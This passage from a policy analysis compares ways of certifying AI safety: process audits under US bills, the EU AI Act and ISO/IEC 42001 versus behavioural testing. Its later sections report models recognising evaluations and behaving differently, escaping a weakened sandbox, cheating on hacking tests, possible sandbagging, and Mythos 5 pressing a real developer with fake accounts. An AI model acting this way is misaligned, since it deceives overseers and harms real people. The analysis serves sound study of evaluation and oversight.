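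The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and response to detected risks were adequate, including for models the company uses only internally. It would report to the government and the developer at least every six months and recommend corrections for any weaknesses it found. The developer would have 14 days to explain its response in writing, and the IVO would have another seven to give a signed opinion on whether that response was adequate. This opinion is the closest thing in the bill to a certificate that a developer's oversight is adequate.

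The July text defines enough by comparing benefits with risks. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose an IVO values a model's expected benefits at $50 billion, and thinks the model could contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. On a simple reading, the model passes if the chance of the disaster is below 5 per cent:

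expected harm = 0.05 × $1 trillion = $50 billion

If the benefits doubled, the tolerable chance of disaster would double too, to 10 per cent. Many people would object, especially those who would suffer in the disaster and get little of the benefit. The standard is also hard to apply, because there is no established way to tell a 1 per cent chance of an unprecedented disaster from a 10 per cent chance.

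To reach such a figure, an IVO would have to consider the models' observed behaviour as well as the developer's oversight process, because the risk also depends on what the models can do and how often they misbehave. The bill lets an IVO ask for evidence on both. Applicants for an IVO licence would have to propose benchmarks and methods.

If new information or a change to a model invalidated a favourable finding before it expired, the IVO would have seven days to report it. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident. These provisions would help if a company changed its systems after an audit, as long as the IVO learned of the change.

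An unfavourable finding would not in itself stop a release. Section 5 of the bill, which governs the assessments, requires the developer to respond to recommended corrections but not to carry them out. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. If the IVO found poor oversight but no such risk, the developer might just publish the report and continue as before.

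The IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, praised the July bill in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, and called for a market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". But catastrophes are rare, so a bad IVO would most likely keep a clean record for years. Suppose an IVO wrongly approves five developers, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. If those chances are independent, the probability that three years pass without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁵, or about 86 per cent. Regulators would need smaller failures, or repeat assessments by someone else, to identify a bad IVO.

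### The revised FRONTIER Act

The July bill had sponsors from both parties, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. In November Trahan published a summary of a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared that version with two rivals on 4 December. None of the three is law, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

The revision keeps the IVOs, a regulator in the Commerce Department and a power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. The July text had likewise applied its minimum requirements to developers' frameworks and left IVOs to judge acceptable risk using government-approved methods.

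The clearest change is that the revised bill would let states keep laws that are more protective. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Trahan's office had said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Under the revised bill, a developer might need an Illinois audit as well as the federal assessments, and could pass one while failing the other.

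States have also considered using private verifiers. Connecticut has a pilot programme for IVOs, alongside rules that Tam describes as narrower than California's and focused on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. California's failed SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and applications. Early drafts of the bill would have given developers of certified products some protection in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage.

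The basis of a certificate matters much more when the certificate gives a developer legal protection, because it can then weaken an injured person's case in court. Customers who doubt a voluntary certificate can simply ignore it. Suppose the assessor checked only that the developer ran its monitoring as promised, and the monitoring was never good enough. The developer could then answer a complaint that its procedure was inadequate by showing that it had followed the procedure. The July FRONTIER Act instead shields a licensed IVO from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

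### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, which would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill relies on IVOs. A developer without a favourable verdict has to wait under MONITOR, whereas under FRONTIER the government has to act to stop the release.

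Even where each model needs approval, an assessor could license a model because it passed tests, because its developer had strong oversight, or for both reasons. But licensing a particular model makes it harder to ignore how that model behaves. An annual report on a company might not mention a model finished two months after the report, whereas an application for approval is about that model.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest towards direct testing. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them internally or released them to customers. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that appeared unacceptably dangerous.

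But the draft would also regulate oversight. It would let CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, require companies to keep a specified level of human oversight and limit how quickly capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Testing a finished model would not show whether humans had supervised the AI systems that helped build it, so the regulator would have to inspect the company's work. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

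### Two routes in the European Union

The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or identifies people from their faces. Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The provider must also set out which managers and staff are responsible for what. This is what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation, but the Act also has requirements for the product itself, such as suitable accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

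A provider can use one of two routes to show that it complies. Under *internal control*, the provider checks its own management system, examines its technical documentation against the product requirements, and confirms that it developed the AI system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. Most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment software, take this route, and no outsider has to approve the product before it goes on sale.

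The other route uses a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. This route mainly applies to biometric systems, whose providers may choose internal control instead only if they fully apply the relevant European standards. AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, goes through the procedure for those products.

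The notified body first assesses whether the management system meets Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation of the particular AI system, and can see the data used to train and test it. If the notified body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It may also get access to the trained model if other ways of verifying compliance are insufficient. After issuing a certificate, it audits the management system periodically, and the provider needs its approval for changes that could affect compliance. A certificate for a high-risk use on the Act's own list lasts up to four years.

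The more demanding European route therefore requires evidence about the product even when the management system is good. A face-recognition company with excellent procedures still has to show that its system is accurate enough. The management review gives some reason to expect that later changes will not spoil the product. Internal control also covers both the management system and the product, but the company does all the checking.

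These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

General-purpose models have no equivalent certificate. Since August 2025 their providers have had to meet documentation and copyright duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

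A company can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that it meets its obligations under the EU AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and judges each model against that level. The developer also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, giving its evaluation results and explaining why it considers the risk acceptable. Independent evaluators also assess the model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified people.

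The code combines a company-wide process with evidence about each model. It is voluntary, so a developer may reject it and satisfy the law in another way. Signing it does not create a legal presumption that the company complies, and the AI Office can still demand information from a company that signed or evaluate its model directly.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and AI Verify

ISO/IEC 42001, under which IBM holds a certificate, is the clearest existing example of process certification. An organisation decides which activities its AI management system will cover, then sets objectives, assesses the risks and chooses controls. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect people, audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct any problems. An annex lists 38 possible controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out.

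A certification body first reviews the documents and the organisation's readiness, then visits to see whether staff follow the system in practice. The auditors look at records and interview staff, so they might well discover, for example, that nobody was on duty at weekends to answer alerts. Certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year.

Auditors would be less likely to discover that the company's risk threshold was too high. The standard requires an organisation to have criteria for acceptable risk, but lets the organisation choose them. Two developers could hold the same certificate even if one was willing to accept a hundred times as much risk as the other. A customer who wants to compare the two needs their criteria and test results, and the certificate contains neither.

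A certificate can also cover only part of a company. A developer could certify the team that builds its customer-service product and leave out the laboratory that trains its most capable models. A careful reader would check the statement of scope before relying on the certificate.

People may misread a management system certificate as covering a product, so ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, forbids clients to use the certification mark in a way that suggests a product conforms.

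A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not establish compliance with the EU AI Act. European standards bodies have drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the quality management duty in Article 17. That duty is to protect people's health, safety and rights from particular products, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 also covers an organisation's own aims for its use of AI. A company might manage AI well in its own interest and still not meet the Act's requirements.

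Singapore's AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022, combines process checks and product tests in one report. It covers 11 principles, including safety, accountability, fairness and human oversight. For each principle, a company answers questions about its processes and cites supporting documents. The original toolkit also ran technical tests for three of the principles: fairness, explainability and robustness.

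A bank could use it on software that approves loans, for example. The process check might cover whether the bank had decided what fairness should mean for this product and recorded its reasons. The technical test would compare error rates between groups of applicants. If the bank had a good process but the software wrongly rejected twice as many creditworthy women as men, the report would include both facts, while a certificate on the process alone would omit the disparity.

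The tests in Singapore's AI Verify cover far fewer principles than its process checks do. Accountability, for instance, depends partly on who answers for a decision, which software tests cannot measure. Singapore later added tests for generative AI, but AI Verify remains voluntary and has no pass mark. Companies normally assess themselves, and a report does not guarantee that a system is safe or free of bias.

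### The schemes compared

Several of the schemes in the table produce a report or a legal duty and no certificate.

| Scheme | Object | Claim checked | Assessor | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developer | Framework exists; developer follows it | No required outside assessor; attorney general enforces | Fines for violations |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developer | Framework exists; developer follows it | No required outside assessor; state enforces | Fines for violations |
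| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Large developer | Developer follows framework; state of internal controls | Independent auditor | Audit is compulsory |
| White House accord | Developer's controls | Controls operate as intended | External auditor hired by the company | None; voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act audit, July text | Large developer | Developer follows framework; state of internal controls | Independent auditor | Would be compulsory; fines for breaking the framework |
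| FRONTIER Act assessment, July text | Very large developer | Safeguards are adequate | Licensed IVO | Developer must respond; referral to government if danger is imminent |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced model | Model qualifies for release | IVO and federal regulator | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier model, with some duties on the developer | Model meets government safety standards | Government evaluators | Government could block release |
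| California SB 813, failed | AI model or application | Risks acceptably reduced | State-approved private body | Early drafts gave some protection in lawsuits |
| EU AI Act, internal control | High-risk AI system | Management system and product meet the Act | Provider itself | Allows CE mark and sale |
| EU AI Act, notified body | High-risk AI system, mainly biometric | Management system and product meet the Act | Notified body | Certificate needed for sale where this route applies |
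| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Developer and each model with systemic risk | Developer follows framework; risk is acceptable | Developer, often with outside evaluators; AI Office supervises | Helps to show compliance; no presumption of it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation's AI management system, within a chosen scope | System meets the standard and staff follow it | Certification body | None by itself |
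| AI Verify | AI system and the processes around it | Processes exist; product's results on some tests | Usually the company itself | None; voluntary |

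## Why observed behaviour may not be enough

The argument for certifying oversight starts from the fact that behaviour is hard to observe from outside. How hard depends partly on how rare the behaviour is. An assessor can find out in an afternoon whether an agent misuses passwords in one task out of ten. Ruling out a misuse rate above one task in a million takes far more tests, and the agent has to behave in those tests as it does in ordinary use.

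### Three million clean trials

Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability *p* on each task, independently of every other task. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a breach is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

If a system has a small probability *p* of failing on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is about *e*^(−*np*). This chance falls to 5 per cent when *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3, so after *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on *p* is about 3/*n*.

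If an agent's true failure rate were above 3/*n*, it would pass *n* trials without a failure less than one time in 20. An agent that passes 300 test tasks without opening a forbidden file might still open one in 1 per cent of tasks. A customer who gives it a million tasks a year could then see 10,000 breaches. To support a claim of no more than one breach in a million tasks, the assessor needs about three million trials without a breach. If the agent opens a forbidden file once during the test, the assessor needs about 4.7 million trials.

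Software engineers worked through this problem in 1993. Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not establish the failure rates that aviation demands of its most critical functions, about one failure per billion hours. By the formula above, establishing that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Littlewood and Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if an assessor knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is roughly an even chance that it will fail in the next 1,000.

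Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American road accidents killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

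AI agents can be tested faster than cars because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. At 20,000 simulated tasks a day, three million trials take 150 days. But a frontier developer may well have replaced the model by then, and strictly the count starts again with the new one. An assessor could carry over some confidence from the old version only by assuming that the new one behaves similarly, which the tests were supposed to establish. The trials also have to differ, because running the same 3,000 tasks a thousand times each mostly provides evidence about those 3,000 tasks.

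Ordinary use supplies trials much faster, and a popular product might handle three million tasks a day, but someone still has to notice the breaches. If a monitor catches only a share *c* of them, a record of *n* tasks with no detected breaches gives an upper bound of 3/(*cn*) on the breach rate, so a monitor that misses half of all breaches doubles the number of tasks needed. By then, customers have already been exposed to the risk, and an outsider usually sees these records only if the developer shares them.

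The developer's own conduct is even harder to judge by counting, because there are few important decisions to count. A company that followed its safety procedure in all of its last 12 releases might still, on that evidence alone, break it in up to 22 per cent of releases.

### Cars that recognised the test

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test from signals such as speed, steering position and air pressure, and switched the pollution controls fully on only while it lasted. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Volkswagen then admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

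Regulators could not have learned how much Volkswagen's cars polluted on the road by repeating the laboratory test, however many times they ran it. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring emissions with portable instruments while driving the cars. The laboratory tests failed, but better evidence about the cars' behaviour corrected the error without any audit of Volkswagen's management.

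Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deceptive software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, and its developer may not know.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) traced its rise from 1 or 2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 per cent in some experimental models. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. Yet the model disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. Counting how often a model mentions a test can therefore badly understate how often it recognises one.

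The figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are even higher. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that considers this possibility may not believe it, and even one that does may behave no differently.

Anthropic tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared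 with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

That is the number an assessor needs. Let *a* be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it suspects a test, *b* the rate when it does not, and *r* the share of cases in which it suspects one. Then

observed rate = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

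Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of cases when it suspects a test and in 5 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90 per cent of test cases but only 10 per cent of real ones, the assessor observes misbehaviour in about 0.6 per cent of cases, while customers get it in about 4.5 per cent. More tests of the same kind would make the assessor's estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the rate customers experience. If the model misbehaved equally often whether or not it suspected a test, its suspicions wouldn't affect the results.

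There is evidence that models can look safer than they are when they know they are being tested. Hobbhahn reports experiments in which removing a model's awareness of testing increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. But OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that six models all did worse on a test of whether they respect warnings than in similar situations from anonymised logs of Codex, the company's programming tool. The difference was between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned an evaluation in their written reasoning in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases and 5 to 24 per cent of real ones.

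Part of the gap seems to come from what the models guessed the test was about. They respected the warning 61 per cent of the time when they guessed correctly that the test was about warnings, but only 23 per cent of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Still, an assessor who assumes that every model behaves better when tested will sometimes be wrong.

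Such a test may still help a customer choose between models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. A ranking can be correct even if every score is off by 20 points, but an error that large would make it impossible to certify that a model misbehaves less than some fixed amount.

### Better scores with two explanations

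Anthropic's own tests show how hard it can be to interpret an improvement. The company put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate an agent. Most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). With that many scenarios, the last figure has a margin of error of less than one percentage point either way.

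But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The fall from 39 per cent to 3.1 per cent could be due to better training, or newer models could be better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI examined an incident involving Mythos 5 and could not agree on which explanation accounted for the better behaviour of newer models.

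The UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

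Here the model made the opposite mistake and took real people for part of a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. An assessor who follows this advice will treat a breach as a reason for concern whatever the model believed at the time, but will find a clean run reassuring only to the extent that the model would have done the same outside the test.

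Tests can also overstate what a model can do. AISI found that all five frontier models it examined tried to cheat on tests of hacking skill, in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026). Some searched the web for the answer and others attacked systems outside the exercise. Models can also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 risk report raises the possibility that a model might hide a dangerous ability in order to improve its chances of release.

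Evaluators can make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of work inside an AI laboratory that four models from 2025 could barely distinguish from real use. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on transcripts of its own staff's work. But OpenAI warns that an environment that looks real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, because better models detect small inconsistencies in invented data. Souly and colleagues' result therefore does not carry over to Mythos 5.2, and an assessor would have to show that each new model cannot tell the tests from real use.

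### Hidden objectives

For the most serious safety claims, more realistic tests may not be enough either. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that AI laws and standards increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, is not liable to escape control and has only limited ability to contribute to a catastrophe. Testers observe a model's outputs in a test environment, and an assessor cannot use that record to distinguish a model that concealed an objective during testing from one that never had one, because both leave the same record.

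They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may well be true, but they object to treating it as better supported than it is.

They sort claims by the evidence each one needs:

| Claim | Behavioural tests | Evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|
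| Bias or errors stay within set limits | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a given ability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

The first two claims concern things an assessor can make happen and count. Even there, someone should check how a model reached its answer before crediting it with an ability, because AISI found cheating. The table also omits the claim that matters most for a release decision, which is that a model lacks a dangerous ability. That claim belongs closer to the bottom than the top, because a model that sandbags would look incapable.

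"Insufficient" does not mean worthless. How far a clean record should reassure an assessor depends on how well the model could hide. Suppose an assessor begins with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model has a hidden objective, and let *h* be the chance that a model with such an objective would get through the tests without revealing it. After a clean result,

suspicion = 0.1*h* / (0.1*h* + 0.9)

If *h* is 10 per cent, the suspicion falls to about 1 per cent. If *h* is 90 per cent, it falls only to about 9 per cent, and the tests have been of little use. Redwood Research suggests measuring how well a model can evade detection, for example by noticing tests or controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and using the result to decide how much to trust the tests. On this view, Seth and Sankarapu's argument was less of a worry when models rarely recognised a test, and it gets stronger as models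 improve.

The paper also reviews 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks, and concludes that, for each one, independent assessors could not get the access needed to check every claim it relies on. This part of the paper is less convincing, because it checks only four of the 21 against the original text and describes California's SB 53 as having no civil penalties, although the state can fine developers that break it. The paper also acknowledges that many of these laws may deliberately ask for good process instead of proof about the model. For instance, an assessor can check whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework without knowing anything about hidden objectives.

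### Where counting works

Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests are often adequate for narrow, measurable properties. For example, a lender can learn from a few thousand applications whether its software wrongly rejects more women than men, and there is no reason to expect the software to behave differently during an audit.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes basing certification on this kind of evidence. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions it covers. An assessor would then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate and issue a certificate only if the bound is below the limit. Separating the two steps would stop engineers from quietly deciding how much risk the public bears when they choose a threshold.

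They illustrate the method with automatic emergency braking. The assessor takes photographs in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian, then makes many copies of each, slightly altered to simulate glare, a scratched lens or electronic noise. For each copy, the assessor records how confident the system was in its most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the assessor can use the curve to estimate how often such disturbances would make the system miss the pedestrian, even if it never did so in the sample. The assessor then averages these estimates over all the photographs and adds a margin for sampling error to get the upper bound.

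Levy and Perl use the braking system as an illustration and did not test a real one. The example's target, borrowed from aviation, is one failure in a billion hours, which is far too ambitious for the method. Under their formula for the margin, estimating a failure rate to within one percentage point with 99 per cent confidence takes about 23,000 photographs. Estimating it to within one in a billion takes about 2 × 10¹⁸. Using the bell curve does not solve this, because a sample of ordinary scores provides little information about the shape of the curve's extreme tail. In one check on a language model, the method estimated a success rate of 94.44 per cent when the true figure was 94.61. That error is small enough for comparing products, but it is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

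The proposal supports certifying on behaviour well when the property is narrow and a failure rate of around 1 per cent is tolerable, but it is harder to apply to an agent that writes and runs software. An engineer can specify a range of glare and scratches, but nobody can list all the situations in which an agent might find somebody else's password. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and unfamiliar conditions from the certificate, and they admit that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. They also found that the bell-curve assumption often failed for language models when characters in the text were altered.

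### Evidence from inside the model

If tests can't rule out a hidden objective, an assessor could examine the developer's oversight processes, but could also look inside the model, which is the approach Seth and Sankarapu favour. One technique is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise a concept, such as deception, from the model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. They also cite an exercise in which teams with access to a model's internals and data did much better at finding a planted hidden objective than a team without the data.

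Developers and evaluators have started to test models by examining and altering their internals. In April 2026 Anthropic published tests on Claude Mythos Preview in which it measured the model's unspoken awareness of being tested and then suppressed it. If that works reliably, an assessor can estimate how a model behaves when it is unaware of being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) calls for outside evaluators to have access to model internals too, because evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests for deception that rely on outputs alone.

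A probe with those error rates would still produce mostly false alarms when deception is rare. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would flag about 97 of them and 10,000 honest responses, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct. A developer could also train a model, perhaps by accident, so that the probe gives the right reading while another part of the network produces the behaviour.

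Seth and Sankarapu take that last objection seriously and call evidence from inside the model necessary but not yet sufficient. They propose a voluntary trial in which an assessor reproduces three results: a probe's accuracy, the effect of disabling the parts of the model that seem responsible for a behaviour, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. Reproducing the first is feasible for models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but reproducing all three is not yet practical for the largest models.

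The trial would also cover only claims that an assessor can check answer by answer, such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons". Nobody can check the absence of a hidden objective that way, so even a successful trial would leave open that claim, which Seth and Sankarapu use to show that behavioural tests fall short. For now, this third kind of evidence competes with oversight evidence mainly because it may improve.

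### The same arithmetic for oversight

The weaknesses of testing do not make process evidence any stronger. Levy and Perl dismiss oversight logs, appointed officers and procedural safeguards as "process proxies", and object that such documentation contains no claim about a system's behaviour that a test could prove false. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini considered whether good engineering practice could make up for the limits of testing. They concluded that it could not justify confidence in extremely low failure rates, and that combining it with tests would help but not solve the problem.

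The 3/*n* rule also applies to oversight. To show that overseers let through no more than one violation in a million, a tester would have to plant three million violations and see every one stopped, compared with 60 in the earlier example. The abilities that make tests unreliable may also weaken oversight. Anthropic's risk report says that models may understand how the company monitors them better than its researchers think they do. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

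Oversight can, however, greatly reduce the number of trials needed if the assessor keeps the behavioural tests. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 realistic tasks without a violation, and its overseers stop all 3,000 violations that the assessor plants in a separate test. The agent then attempts violations in at most about one task in 1,000, and at most about one in 1,000 of those gets through. Together, these limits imply at most about one harmful violation in a million tasks. Showing this takes 6,000 trials, instead of the three million needed with behavioural tests alone.

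The multiplication is valid only if the violations the agent attempts are no harder to stop than the planted ones. Butler and Finelli criticised a similar calculation in 1993. Engineers hoped to make software extremely reliable by having separate teams write several versions, which they assumed would rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could confirm that the versions failed independently at the rates that mattered. An agent and the AI model that monitors it may share blind spots in the same way, especially if one company trained both. The calculation also needs a separate estimate of how many violations the agent attempts, because an assessor cannot learn this from planted violations.

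## Does better oversight go with better conduct?

Economists can use data from older industries to check the second premise of the argument for substitution, that better oversight goes with better conduct. Companies in those industries have held certificates for their internal processes for decades, and American regulators have records of how much toxic waste they release, how often they break pollution rules and how many of their workers get hurt. Economists can rarely see how good a company's oversight is, so most compare companies that hold a certificate, belong to a scheme or have to obey a planning law with companies that don't.

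### Who gets certified

Certified companies may behave differently from uncertified ones because certification made them improve, which economists call a treatment effect. Or they may already have been different when they applied, which economists call selection. Selection can make certified companies look better or worse than the rest, because careful companies find the certificate easy to get and careless ones may want it to deflect criticism.

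observed difference = effect of the certificate + difference that would have existed anyway

Suppose uncertified AI developers average ten serious incidents a year and certified ones average six. If the certified developers would have averaged six anyway, certification prevented no incidents, though a customer who chooses a certified developer still gets a safer one. Suppose instead that careless developers seek certification, and that it cuts their average from 14 incidents a year to ten. Certified and uncertified developers then have the same incident rate, even though certification prevents an average of four incidents a year per certified developer.

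The first case supports only the weak version of the premise, that companies with good processes tend to be careful, while the second supports only the strong version, that the processes themselves improve conduct.

### Laws that make every company plan

If a law requires every company to plan, careful companies can no longer opt in while careless ones opt out. Fourteen American states, including Massachusetts with the law described earlier, have required factories to plan how to use or release less toxic material. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants under such laws with plants elsewhere, using a sample of about 31,000. Plants that had to plan were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, and their total toxic releases fell further. The extra fall was nearly 30 per cent, and it faded after about six years.

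This result is the best evidence for the strong version of the premise. It is a little surprising, because a state may require a plan without requiring the factory to carry it out. Planning probably shows a factory some changes that would save it money, and the factory makes them without being threatened. That would also explain why the effect fades, since a factory eventually runs out of cheap improvements. An AI developer that reviews its own monitoring might find cheap improvements too, but the result gives little reason to expect that a plan would make a developer hold back a profitable model.

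States chose whether to pass the laws, though, and if those that did also had stricter inspectors or greener voters, releases there might have fallen faster anyway. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* reduces this worry by using the different dates on which states adopted their programmes, and finds strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution.

Another difficulty is that factories report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on how well regulators can verify them. A factory that switches from guessing to careful measurement may report higher releases even if it pollutes no more than before.

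Illness is harder for a company to misreport. In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration required juice makers to adopt HACCP, the planning system that meat plants already used. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) uses national records of food poisoning from 1998 to 2008 to estimate that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. The paper uses a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group that the rule did not affect from the change in juice-related illness.

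HACCP planning may not deserve the credit, though. Food Safety Magazine's *Recent FDA Juice HACCP Regulations* reports that the FDA's scientific advisers had recommended HACCP together with a standard for results. The FDA adopted that standard, which requires juice makers to cut the number of dangerous microbes by a factor of 100,000. A critic in Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* says the solution was pasteurisation, not HACCP.

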